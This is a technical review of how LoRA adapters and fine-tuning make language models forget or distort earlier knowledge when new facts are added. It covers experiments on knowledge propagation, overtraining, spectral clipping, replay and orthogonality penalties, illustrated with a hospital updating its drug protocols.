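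Training also made the model less likely to decline to answer. It declined 15% of the questions before training, about 4% after learning a single fact, and almost none after learning ten or more. Every training example had an answer, so the model had no examples of when to decline. For a hospital this could be worse than the lost facts, because a wrong answer looks the same as a right one. The drop in refusals also inflates the apparent gains, since some of the facts counted as newly learned were answers to questions the model had previously declined.

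With 3,000 new facts, adding ten known facts to the training data for each new one cut the rate at which facts moved to a worse category from 0.235 to 0.149, but the adapter then learned only 48% of the new facts in the same ten passes. Adding ten known facts or ten paraphrases per new fact also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, though paraphrases raised scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The learning rate of 0.001 was fairly aggressive, so gentler settings might have done less harm.

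Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, built a network of 432,562 facts checked against Wikidata, linking facts that share an entity. They used LoRA to teach four models false replacements, such as Lyon as the capital of France, then tested the models on facts up to five links away. In about 139,000 tests of facts that the models had known, 36% of answers flipped from right to wrong. The rate ranged from 21% for Gemma-4-31B to 52% for Qwen3.5-9B.

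In all four models, facts with popular answers (those shared by many other facts) flipped more often than facts with rare answers. This is surprising because earlier research found rare facts harder to learn and retain. Confusion between similar names explains little of the difference, because pairs with very similar names made up less than 1% of the tests, although they flipped 64% of the time.

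Whether the errors travel along the links between facts is less clear. In a separate test on Qwen3.5-9B, the flip rate was 94% one step from the altered fact and 75% at five steps. When Zhang and colleagues taught the same model 100 false statements at once, 90% of the held-out facts flipped, although they shared no entity with the statements. This looks more like general damage than an error spreading between neighbouring facts. The scoring required an exact match to the answer or a known alias, so some correct answers in an unexpected format may also have counted as flips. The difference between popular and rare answers is more reliable evidence because both underwent the same training, though Zhang and colleagues concede that relation type may explain part of it. Their updates also contradicted what the models knew, so a new protocol that contradicts nothing may do less harm.

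### Why longer pretraining can make a model easier to damage

The damage also depends on the base model, and a better base model isn't always more robust to fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with one billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining. The version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion before fine-tuning, but worse after instruction tuning, by up to 3% on a test of instruction following and about 2% on several general tests. They call this catastrophic overtraining.

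To find the cause, they pretrained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens. Adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights did more damage the longer a model had trained. Longer pretraining improves the model, but it also increases the damage from any later change to the weights. Beyond some point the damage outweighs the improvement, and that point comes sooner when the changes are larger. An OLMo model with seven billion parameters showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens, so the effect is not a general reason to prefer base models with less training.

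Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace the growing fragility to the way developers lower the learning rate during pretraining. They explain it through sharpness, a measure of how steeply the loss curves upwards around the trained weights. Near a minimum, moving the weights a distance δ in a direction with curvature s raises the loss by about ½sδ², so the same move raises the loss about ten times as much where the curvature is ten times as high.

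Simple gradient descent can't settle at a minimum where the curvature s is too high for the learning rate η. Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by (1 − ηs), so the distance shrinks only if s is below 2/η. This limit is 20 at η = 0.1 and 200 at η = 0.01. When developers reduce the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, the model can move into regions of higher curvature, and later fine-tuning then does more damage. Language models train with more complicated optimisers, so this limit doesn't apply to them exactly. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for language models is indirect.

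Their results on fine-tuning itself are easier to use. They fine-tuned four one-billion-parameter models at a range of learning rates. At equal training loss, higher rates gave lower scores on general tests. Within a single step, the shift in the model's internal vectors grew roughly in proportion to the step size, while the improvement in loss grew more slowly. A few large steps therefore disturb the model more than many small ones that achieve the same reduction in loss.

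An adapter's BA is also a change to the weights, so the same sensitivity should apply to it, and the LoRA experiments on RoBERTa did show more forgetting at higher learning rates. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA learns best at about ten times the learning rate for full fine-tuning, although the two rates don't correspond to equal changes in W. Someone who chooses the rate only by the adapter's score on the new domain may lose more of the model's general knowledge than necessary.

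### Ways to reduce the damage

Several methods restrict the adapter during training, and they differ in what they treat as dangerous. LaLoRA, from Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, penalises changes to those adapter weights that matter most for general text. In its simplest form, it minimises

loss on the new data + (λ/2) Σⱼ Fⱼ(θⱼ − θⱼ⁰)²

where θⱼ is an adapter weight, θⱼ⁰ its starting value, and Fⱼ an estimate of how sharply the loss on general data curves along that weight. The estimate comes from squared gradients on a small sample of general data, because the original pretraining data is usually unavailable. B starts at zero, so a small change to A alone has no effect on the output, and when the estimate comes from that starting point this form of the penalty falls entirely on B.

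Sliwa and colleagues tested LaLoRA on a Llama model fine-tuned for mathematics. LaLoRA balanced learning and forgetting better than methods that choose weights by their activations or singular vectors. There is still a tradeoff between the two, controlled by the setting λ, and the penalty can protect only knowledge that the general sample represents.

Spectral clipping limits the strength of the adapter's terms instead. Wi and Park (2026) present one such method, SCLoRA, in *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?* They write the adapter as a sum of terms with explicit singular values and cap each value at a chosen quantile of the singular values of W. If the cap is the median, no term of the adapter can be stronger than the median term of W. This should make it hard for an intruder to reach the top of the spectrum, though weaker ones could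 still appear further down. They report higher task scores and less forgetting than with LoRA and several of its variants.

Their theoretical argument is weaker than the idea. It approximates the log-probability of the adapted weights, given the pretraining data, by a quadratic formula, which implies

log-probability ≤ starting value − ½ λ_min(F)(σ₁² + … + σᵣ²)

where the σ are the adapter's singular values and λ_min(F) is the curvature in the least sensitive direction. (Wi and Park state the bound with the square root of the sum and without the half, but the squared form is the one that follows from the approximation.) A large network has many directions in which its weights can move with almost no effect, so λ_min(F) is probably close to zero, and the bound then says very little. An adapter with large singular values in harmless directions needn't cause forgetting. A theoretical study of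 a simplified transformer by Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, gives some independent support for limiting size, because forgetting there sets in abruptly once the adapter's change exceeds a threshold. A second threshold depends on the network's depth.

An adapter can also start from selected parts of W. Of two earlier methods, PiSSA trains the components of W with the largest singular values, and MiLoRA trains those with the smallest. *Least but not Last* (2026) proposes training the ones in between. On one of its benchmarks, plain LoRA reached 92.95% accuracy with a forgetting score of 6.6. The largest components gave 93.3% and 4.6, the smallest 93.4% and 2.1, and a middle band 93.7% and 2.2. All three choices reduced forgetting, and avoiding the largest components reduced it further. Choosing the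 middle components over the smallest barely changed forgetting and raised accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. On another benchmark, plain LoRA's forgetting score was only 0.4, which left little to improve.

Xu, Min and colleagues (2026), in *A Margin Perspective on LoRA*, derive the trade-off exactly, but only for a much simpler model. They study a linear classifier whose old and new inputs are nearly at right angles to each other and which can separate all the classes perfectly. They measure safety on the old data by the margin, the smallest gap C between the score of the right class and that of the best wrong one, divided by the overall size of the weights. When the old and new inputs are exactly at right angles, the best adapter gives BAx = 0 for every old input x. The margin then changes from

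C / ‖W‖ to C / √(‖W‖² + ‖BA‖²)

where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights. An adapter as large as W reduces it by 29%, and a stronger penalty on the adapter's size reduces it less, at the expense of the margin on the new data.

But in this exact case the model's scores on the old inputs don't change, so neither do its answers. The analysis explains why an adapter for an unrelated domain may do little harm. It applies much less to facts that resemble what the model already knows, such as a new drug protocol in a model that has learned general medicine, because those inputs overlap with the old ones. The resulting method, MaLoRA, is a rule for weighting adapters when merging them, not a way to train a safer one.

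Zhang and colleagues' method, PopAnchor, protects behaviour directly by adding a penalty when the updated model's answer probabilities on a small set of popular facts move away from the original ones. On Qwen3.5-9B, using 100 such facts reduced the average flip rate from 80% to 68%, while randomly chosen facts reduced it only to 75%. In one of the tests with 100 simultaneous updates, the rate fell from 90% to 41%. PopAnchor helps, but a model that loses 41% of the tested facts is still badly damaged.

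Careful tuning of plain LoRA can sometimes improve a model on a domain task without reducing its general ability. Ashkboos, Desai and Ghita (2026), in *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation*, trained Qwen3-8B to sort 200,000 financial headlines into 35 types of event. From 432 training runs over a grid of settings, they kept only the five configurations that beat the frozen model on every measure, including three tests of general ability. Four of the five used a learning rate of 0.00005. Accuracy on the headlines rose from 77% to 80–81% in these configurations, and the general scores stayed close to those of the frozen model.

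The selection rule guarantees part of that result, since it discarded every configuration that lost general ability on average. The small gains on the general tests may be noise, since the frozen model's score on one of them varied by several points between repeated runs. Sorting headlines also requires little new knowledge, so the study can't show that an adapter that adds many new facts would be equally harmless.

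Ashkboos and colleagues then tested whether training on a larger model's written reasoning as well as the label helps. In one configuration, with most of the weight on the label, this raised the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 62.5% to 63.9%. But accuracy on the headlines fell from 80.6% to 78.0%, erasing about four-fifths of the adapter's gain over the frozen model. Splitting the adapter into one part for the reasoning and one for the label didn't improve results further, and shortening the reasoning didn't close the gap with training on labels alone.

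## Does the added knowledge survive later fine-tuning?

A hospital that trained an adapter on last year's protocols will want to add this year's. Unless it trains a separate adapter for them, the new training changes weights that the old answers depend on, which can make those answers wrong.

### How a new fact changes an old answer

A single weight matrix is enough to show where the damage comes from. Suppose the unit vector k₁ stands for a question about drug A, and W maps it to the stored answer, so Wk₁ = v₁. Training now has to teach the model the answer v₂ for drug B, whose question has the unit vector k₂. W currently returns Wk₂, so the output needs the correction e = v₂ − Wk₂. Gradient descent on the squared error only ever adds multiples of ek₂ᵀ to W, and it ends at

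W′ = W + ek₂ᵀ

This gives the right answer for drug B, because k₂·k₂ = 1. For drug A it gives

W′k₁ = v₁ + (k₂·k₁)e

Learning the new answer changes the old one by the new answer's correction multiplied by the overlap between the two keys. If the keys are orthogonal, the old answer doesn't change, which is why some methods try to make successive updates orthogonal.

Now let the overlap be 0.3, and let the output be two scores, one for "5 mg" and one for "10 mg". Drug A's answer is 5 mg, stored as (1, 0). If W holds nothing else, it returns (0.3, 0) for drug B. The right output for drug B is (0, 1), so the correction is (−0.3, 1), and drug A's scores become

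(1, 0) + 0.3 × (−0.3, 1) = (0.91, 0.30)

The model still answers 5 mg. Suppose two more drugs follow, both with a dose of 10 mg, and their keys also overlap k₁ by 0.3 but are at right angles to each other and to k₂. Drug A's scores fall to (0.82, 0.60) and then to (0.73, 0.90), so the model gives the wrong dose. If the three new drugs had three different doses, each wrong dose would have scored only 0.30 and the model would still have answered 5 mg. The damage therefore depends on both the overlap of the keys and how much the new answers have in common.

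LoRA changes the overlap without removing it. B starts at zero, so the first training step changes only B, and the relevant overlap is between Ak₁ and Ak₂, the keys after A reduces them to r numbers. With a random A of rank 16, this typically differs from the original overlap by about 0.25 in either direction, so even unrelated facts can slightly disturb each other.

### Twenty facts in a row

O'Neill and colleagues measured this in a real model by teaching Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts, most of which contradict what it learned in pretraining. One describes Zorvathine, a metal that melts when it gets colder than −10 °C. For each fact, they trained a new rank-16 adapter on all the attention and feed-forward matrices and merged it into the model before starting on the next, so each new fact went into weights that all the previous ones had changed.

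They compared two kinds of training data. Repeated-statement training presents the same fact over and over in two fixed formats. Varied-example training uses 24 different texts about the fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences in some situation, and contrasts with common knowledge. The test questions did not appear in either kind of data, and they came in five types:

| Type | Example question | Answer |
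|---|---|---|
| Recall | How does Zorvathine change state? | It melts below −10 °C |
| Paraphrase | What does Zorvathine do when colder than −10 °C? | It melts |
| Application | How could someone turn solid Zorvathine into a liquid? | Cool it below −10 °C |
| Composition | Could a Zorvathine flask hold liquid nitrogen? | No, the cold would melt it |
| Counterfactual | What does cooling do to Zorvathine, unlike normal metals? | It melts it |

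Strict grading accepts only the conclusion the question asks for. Lenient grading also accepts an answer that states the fact without drawing the conclusion, such as a reply to the flask question that gives only the melting behaviour. Under lenient grading, the untrained model answered 4% of the questions correctly, and 91% with the fact in its prompt. Right after a fact was added, lenient accuracy was 26 to 28 points higher than strict accuracy when the training used repeated statements, but only 3 to 4 points higher when it used varied examples. Training eight times as long on repeated statements did not consistently improve accuracy on the questions that require using the fact.

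After adding the twentieth fact, O'Neill and colleagues retested the first nineteen. They scored every question type except the counterfactual ones under strict grading.

| How the model learned each fact | Accuracy on the first 19 facts |
|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 1% |
| Off-policy distillation | 13% |
| On-policy distillation, forward KL | 27% |
| On-policy distillation, reverse KL | 31% |
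| Varied examples | 46% |

In distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities for each next token. Here the teacher was the model before it was trained on the new fact, with that fact in its prompt, and the student had to give the same probabilities without the fact in its prompt. Off-policy distillation trains on answers that the teacher wrote in advance, and on-policy distillation on answers that the student writes during training. Forward and reverse KL both measure the difference between the two models' probabilities, but forward KL weights it by the teacher's probabilities and reverse KL by the student's. All three versions used the prompts from the varied examples and still did worse than direct training on the example answers. Part of the reason may be that every earlier update had already damaged the teacher.

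The difference between repeated statements and varied examples also appeared on a second set of invented facts (2.9% for repeated statements and 36.8% for varied examples). A wider comparison varied the training data, the training method, and whether the update used LoRA or full fine-tuning. Across the 15 usable combinations, a larger gap between lenient and strict accuracy after one fact tended to go with lower retention after twenty (rank correlation −0.68).

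### The later data decide

The twenty-fact test changed the training data for all the facts at once, so it can't show whether a fact lasts because of how the model learned it or because of what the model learned afterwards. O'Neill and colleagues separated these explanations by teaching a model one original fact and then ten later ones, using either kind of data for the original fact and either kind for the later ones. They repeated this with 24 original facts and three random seeds. The table gives strict accuracy on the original fact after the model had been taught the later ones.

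| | Later facts: repeated statements | Later facts: varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original fact: repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Original fact: varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Teaching the later facts with varied examples raised retention of the original fact by an average of 37.6 points (95% confidence interval 28.9 to 46.3). Teaching the original fact with varied examples changed retention by −2.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero (interval −9.2 to 4.1). A hospital that uses varied examples to teach a model its first set of protocols therefore gets little protection against forgetting if it doesn't also use them for the next set.

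An original fact taught by repetition did as well in the end as one taught with examples. This is surprising because repetition initially leaves a model worse at using a fact. Varied training on later facts may also teach the model how to use facts it has already learned, which could explain the result.

The cause of the 37.6-point difference is less certain than its size. Training for 24 steps on one repeated sentence changes the weights more than 24 steps on varied examples, and O'Neill and colleagues did not control for this. Larger updates generally cause more forgetting, so some of the benefit of varied examples may come from the smaller update. If so, training on repeated statements with a lower learning rate might achieve part of the same benefit. The invented facts also contradicted the model's existing knowledge, and models may learn and forget differently when new facts fit with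 what they already know.

### Lost access or erasure

A model that fails every question about a fact may have lost it, or may still hold it in a form that the questions no longer bring out. O'Neill and colleagues looked for traces by tracking ℓ, the log-probability that the model gives to a standard sentence stating the fact. They put it on a scale where 0 is the value in the original model and 1 is the value right after the fact went in:

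s = (ℓ_now − ℓ_original) / (ℓ_after writing − ℓ_original)

If learning the fact raised ℓ from −60 to −20, for example, and later training lowered it to −32.4, s would be 0.69.

With repeated statements, the model failed every question about a fact after the twentieth update in 54 cases, counting each fact once per random seed. The median s in these cases was 0.69, so the model had typically kept more than two-thirds of the gain in log-probability. Of the 327 wrong answers in these cases, 225 contained something from a fact taught later. This fits the single-matrix example, in which drug A's score remained fairly high but a newer answer's score overtook it.

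The log-probability is indirect evidence, though, because nineteen rounds of training on short declarative sentences might make any such sentence more probable, including one about a fact the model never learned. Comparing s with the change for untaught facts would show how much of the 0.69 is specific to the taught fact. O'Neill and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not show that anyone could recover the forgotten answers, for instance by decoding them from the model's internal vectors.

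General damage to the models could also explain the failures. After twenty facts taught with varied examples, the models' average score on a small set of mathematics, knowledge and formatting questions fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. The same models could still use the twenty facts when O'Neill and colleagues put them back in the prompt, with 77.4% strict accuracy on application and composition questions. They had therefore not lost the ability to reason with such facts. But these checks don't cover the models trained on repeated statements, where 51 more facts failed completely than under varied examples.

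Other researchers had already proposed that much forgetting is lost access. *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothesis by Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) that a model first infers what task a prompt sets and then applies the matching ability. Under this hypothesis, fine-tuning biases the inference towards the new task, so the old ability remains but goes unused. O'Neill and colleagues report that Kotha and colleagues found the old behaviour returned when prompts looked less like the fine-tuning data.

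Sun and colleagues looked for the same effect in models of up to 13 billion parameters that had learned a series of language tasks. They use the term "pseudo forgetting" for cases where a model keeps an ability but the original instructions no longer activate it. In one test, they gave the model the beginning of a correct explanation and let it continue. On a task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another, Llama2-13B returned to its old accuracy when given the first 40% of the explanation, while the much smaller Qwen2-0.5B needed 80%. They estimate that anything beyond the first 20% can reveal information about the answer. When given 20%, the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters recovered only part of their lost accuracy.

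In another test, they took 100 questions per task that the model had answered correctly before the later training and wrongly after it. For each question, an algorithm searched for a string of meaningless tokens that would restore the correct answer when added to the instructions. It succeeded for more than 90% of the questions. This is limited evidence that the knowledge survived, because the search was aimed at the correct answer, or at the start of a correct explanation, and might also have worked for questions the model could never answer, especially in tasks with only two or three possible answers. The searches aimed at the start of an explanation are more convincing, since the model had to produce the rest itself.

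Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, ran a cleaner test with facts. They pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps. They then briefly retrained the model on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to about 96%, even when the retraining came at the end of the training on new people. Because the retraining contained nothing about the people in the test, the model could answer only from what it still knew.

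The model had lost very little of what it knew about the original people, although its answers suggested it had lost nearly everything. It had learned these facts over 80,000 steps of pretraining, however, which probably fixes them far more firmly than a short adapter run does. A hospital could run the same kind of test on its own model: retrain briefly on some of the old protocols, and ask about the others. If the other answers return, the facts were still there. (Knowledge that someone removed on purpose may return in the same way.)

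### Forgetting that reverses itself

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how facts can disappear from a model's answers within a few steps and still be intact. They write the key of fact i as

kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ

where μ is a unit vector shared by all the facts and eᵢ is a random unit vector specific to one of them. Questions about people's home towns share most of their wording, for example, and differ in the name. In a space with many dimensions the specific parts are nearly at right angles, so any two keys overlap by about α. With α = 0.3, this is the overlap in the example of the four drugs.

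Training on new facts then moves the internal vector h of every old fact in the same direction:

rate of change of h ≈ −α × (average error gradient over the new facts)

If the new answers all come from one region of the vocabulary, the errors push in the same direction, and the model's predictions for every old fact shift towards that region. The model forgets the old facts only slowly if the new answers are spread over the whole vocabulary, because the predictions then shift towards no particular region.

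Palit and colleagues trained a small transformer on facts about two groups of invented people, A and B, with group A's answers drawn from one half of the possible answers and group B's from the other. They then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers all came from group B's half. Recall of group A fell to 12%, partly recovered without any further training on group A, and then slowly declined. At the lowest point, the model still ranked the right answer first among the answers in group A's half for 86% of the facts. It could still tell the people in group A apart, but it now ranked answers from group B's half above theirs.

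The recovery comes from normalisation, a standard step in transformers that rescales each internal vector to a fixed length. When the shared shift is large, it takes up most of that length, leaving little for the part that identifies a particular fact. This does not harm the new facts until the model has learned them individually. The shift then obscures their details too, so training reduces it, and the model can recall the old facts again. Small changes specific to each old fact build up more slowly, and nothing reverses them. Palit and colleagues regard only this slow erosion as catastrophic.

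They repeated the experiment on OLMo 2 1B, an open pretrained model, using 422 real facts, 87% of which it recalled beforehand. In one run, they trained it on invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities and languages, and in another, on the manufacturers of real products. They then removed the term with the largest singular value from the total change in each of 112 weight matrices and tested the model again.

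| New facts | Training step | Old facts, as trained | Old facts, term removed | New facts, as trained | New facts, term removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

The removed term made up only about 15% of the change in a typical matrix, measured by the sum of squares. Removing a random term of the same size had no effect on the old facts. After the actual term was removed, the model gave the old answers again, which is better evidence of lost access than a log-probability.

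The edit also removed part of what the model had just learned, but it worked better than stopping the training earlier. The edited model recalled 66% of the products and 79% of the old facts. At the point in training where the unedited model recalled the same share of products, it recalled 72% of the old facts.

The product run is probably closer to what a hospital would experience. The model did not recover its old facts with further training, even after it had learned every new one. Palit and colleagues suggest that this is because the type of product helps predict the type of manufacturer, so the shared shift keeps helping with the new facts and training does not reduce it. A drug's class similarly helps predict its dose. But they studied only one pretrained model, and the two sets of new facts differed in other ways. They also trained the model's own weights, so the results may not apply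 directly to adapters.

### Forgetting with real data

Reported forgetting rates for LoRA vary widely. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, a small, older language model, on several classification tasks in sequence. Average forgetting was 0.6% with LoRA and 19.9% with full fine-tuning, but LoRA finished with lower average accuracy (59.5% against 64.5%). However, classification tasks like these add few new facts.

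Forgetting is much worse when new facts replace old ones. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) took an adapter that already held one set of facts and trained it on new ones. With standard LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B, forgetting was 12.19% when the new facts came from a different dataset, and 55.28% on a dataset of facts that change over time, such as the successive heads of Amazon. Questions about the same company at different dates have nearly the same key, so the overlap is close to 1 and the update for the new answer applies almost fully to the old one. Revised protocols for the same drug would be a similar case.

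In a medical example, Nejati Manzari, Asgariandehkordi and colleagues (2026, *Sparse Spectral LoRA*) fine-tuned a version of Qwen that answers questions about images. They trained it first on Harvard-FairVLMed, a set of images of the back of the eye, and then for 15 epochs (passes through the data) on PathVQA, which contains pathology images. When they tested it on the eye images again, the model trained with plain LoRA had lost more than 50% of its original accuracy. A version that divides the adapter into several smaller experts and selects some of them for each input lost more than 20%. Their own method, which starts the experts from different parts of the original weights, lost about 5%.

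The loss with plain LoRA is large enough to concern anyone who trains one medical adapter on several specialties in turn. But it doesn't show how much knowledge about eye disease the model lost, because training on PathVQA could also have changed how the model answers, for instance by teaching it a different style of short answer. Briefly retraining the model on some of the eye images and testing it on the rest would help distinguish lost knowledge from a change in how it answers. The developers of the winning method also ran the comparison, and they may have tuned their own method more carefully than the alternatives.

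Later training doesn't always do this much damage. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, trained Llama-3.2-3B on educational web pages from three successive half-years, starting with the first half of 2024. They tested it on questions from the news, scored by macro-F1, which gives every answer option equal weight. On questions about the first half of 2024, the score rose from 0.482 to 0.506 after the first round of training and was still 0.503 after two more. On questions about 2020 to 2023, it was 0.536 before all three rounds and 0.535 after. Repeated runs can differ by about 0.015, so the gain for early 2024 is rather uncertain, but the scores show no sign that forgetting accumulated.

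The most likely reason is that the model kept seeing old material, which works as a form of replay. Only about 30–40% of the web addresses in each crawl had never appeared in an earlier one. A hospital that trains only on its changed protocols would not get the benefit of replay.

Many individual answers also changed even when average scores stayed stable. Öncel and colleagues compared six models before and after a single round of training. On true-or-false questions about events from before the models' original training data ended, between 8.5% and 13.1% of answers went from right to wrong. Some of these changes must be due to chance, since a model that is guessing is right half the time. Across 191 comparisons, the models lost about 0.6 correct answers for each additional one they gained.

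The three-round test trained all the weights, so it doesn't show that a series of adapters would retain the knowledge equally well. In a single round on the same model, LoRA came close to full training on questions about events after the original training data ended. It scored 0.525 at rank 128 and 0.534 at rank 256, compared with 0.540 for full training and 0.484 for the model before either kind of training.

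## How can earlier knowledge be kept when new knowledge is added?

A hospital that adds new protocols to a model every year can protect the old ones in four main ways.

| Strategy | What the hospital has to keep | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Replay old examples | Some of the old training data | Training on old examples again |
| Restrict the update | All earlier adapters | A penalty to compute during training |
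| Train on the model's own outputs | Only the new data | Generating text during training |
| Use one adapter per domain | All earlier adapters | Choosing the right adapter for each question |

Researchers have tested these strategies on different models and tasks, so most of the scores below can't be compared across strategies.

### Replaying old examples

Replay means training on some old examples again while the model learns new material. This happened by accident with the overlapping web crawls described earlier. Doing it on purpose requires deciding how many old examples to keep and when to use them.

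Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FOREVER*, keep 2% of the training data from each task. They trained LoRA adapters on sequences of tasks with 1,000 examples each, so 20 examples remained from each earlier task. They time the replays by how far the adapter's weights Θ have moved since the current task began:

τₜ = ‖Θ₁ − Θ₀‖ + ‖Θ₂ − Θ₁‖ + … + ‖Θₜ − Θₜ₋₁‖

The distance the weights move in the first 24 steps counts as one "model day". Replay happens after 1, 2, 4, 7, 15 and 30 model days, a spacing borrowed from research on human memory. If that distance is 0.6, for example, the first four replays come at distances of 0.6, 1.2, 2.4 and 4.2. The seventh model day fell between about steps 140 and 180, depending on the task.

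The replays are closest together at the start of training on a new task because the model forgets fastest then. Its loss on earlier tasks rose by 0.0023 per step over the first 60 steps, but by only 0.0003 per step between steps 240 and 300.

Each replay minimises

loss on the stored examples + β Σⱼ(Θⱼ − Θⱼ*)²

where Θ* is the set of weights at the end of the previous task. The factor β grows when recent updates are large compared with those in the first 24 steps, so the pull towards the old weights is strongest when the model is changing quickly.

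The table shows results for Qwen3-0.6B on a sequence of 15 instruction-following tasks. The last column compares each earlier task's score at the end of the sequence with its score right after the model learned it.

| Method | Average final score | Average change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 8.2 | −27.4 |
| O-LoRA (no stored examples) | 23.7 | −17.5 |
| Replay at fixed intervals | 34.7 | −14.5 |
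| FOREVER | 42.1 | −2.9 |
| Training on all tasks together | 48.2 | – |

Most of the improvement over plain fine-tuning comes from storing examples, and the spacing matters less. In a separate test with the same amount of replay, memory-based spacing scored 42.5, even spacing 40.9, and the reversed order, with the longest gaps first, 37.2. Removing the pull towards the old weights lowered the score to 39.9. Keeping 50% of the old data instead of 2% raised the score to 46.4.

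These results may not carry over to facts. Twenty examples can show a model how to sort reviews, but twenty protocols out of a thousand don't contain the doses in the other 980. They could still help if the model still stores those doses but can't retrieve them. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, retraining on half of the invented people restored the answers about the other half. Feng and colleagues tested only classification and instruction following, so it is still unknown how well a small sample of facts protects the rest. The stored examples are also copies of the training data, so a hospital that receives a deletion request has to remove the patient's records from them too.

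### Restricting the update

A hospital that can't keep its old training data could instead keep its old adapters, freeze them, and train a new one alongside them. Freezing keeps the old weights the same, but the model's answers on old tasks can still change because, as *SPACE-LoRA* (2026) points out, the new adapter still adds BAx to the layer's output when x comes from an old task.

O-LoRA, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, tries to prevent this by making each new adapter respond to different directions in the input than the earlier ones. In the version that O'Neill and colleagues tested, adapter number k minimises

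loss on the new fact + λ Σᵢ ‖AᵢAₖᵀ‖²

where the sum runs over all earlier adapters. The entries of AᵢAₖᵀ are the dot products between the rows of an old adapter and those of the new one. The penalty is zero when all these rows are at right angles.

O'Neill and colleagues used the penalty while teaching Qwen3-4B twenty facts in a row. Each fact had its own rank-16 adapter on two of the matrices in every attention layer. They measured the overlap between adapters on a scale from 0, when the two sets of directions are at right angles, to 1, when they span the same space. The penalty reduced the average overlap from 0.0076 to 0.0029. Average accuracy over three runs on questions that require using the first nineteen facts was 44.4% without the penalty and 46.7% with it. A 2.3-point difference over three runs doesn't establish that the penalty helps. The usual procedure of merging each adapter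 before training the next, which they applied to more of the model's matrices, gave 45.6%.

The penalty had little overlap to remove, because adapters trained without it overlapped only slightly more than random ones would. Two random 16-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space overlap by 16/d on average, which is 0.00625 for Qwen3-4B, whose internal vectors have 2,560 entries. The penalty reduced the overlap to well below that level. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) reports a similar result for image classification, where forgetting was 13.5% with plain LoRA and 12.9% with O-LoRA, and the angle between the adapters' subspaces was about 60° in both cases. The paper argues that such penalties help only when the adapters would otherwise overlap more.

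Even then, the penalty may protect little, because it compares the adapters, while the damage depends on the questions. Early in training, the amount a new adapter shifts an old answer depends on how much the keys of the old and new questions overlap after the new adapter's matrix A has reduced them. The old adapter doesn't affect this shift. The penalty makes the overlap small only if the old questions' keys lie mainly along the directions that the old adapter measures, and sixteen directions out of 2,560 probably capture only a small part of those keys. Two questions with nearly the same wording can therefore interfere even when their adapters are exactly at right angles. *DevFD* (2025), a study of detecting faked faces, also found that forgetting stayed severe with this kind of penalty alone, and added a constraint on the gradients.

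O-LoRA did much better than plain fine-tuning in the comparison by Feng and colleagues, but on all three of their benchmarks it scored below every method that stored old examples.

### Training on the model's own outputs

Training can also limit changes to the model's answers instead of changes to its weights. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with different settings and measured forgetting on six general tests. Among models that learned the new task equally well, those trained by reinforcement learning forgot much less.

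They then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting. The best one was the KL divergence between the original model π₀ and the trained model π, averaged over prompts x from the new task:

KL(π₀‖π) = Σ_y π₀(y|x) log [π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)]

Computing the KL divergence requires no old data. In a small image network, a curve fitted to the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, the KL divergence explained 71%.

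The image network also provides the best evidence that forgetting depends on the distance rather than on reinforcement learning itself. The network was trained to respond to a handwritten even digit with any even digit, and to an odd digit with any odd one. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels were closest to the network's existing predictions. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

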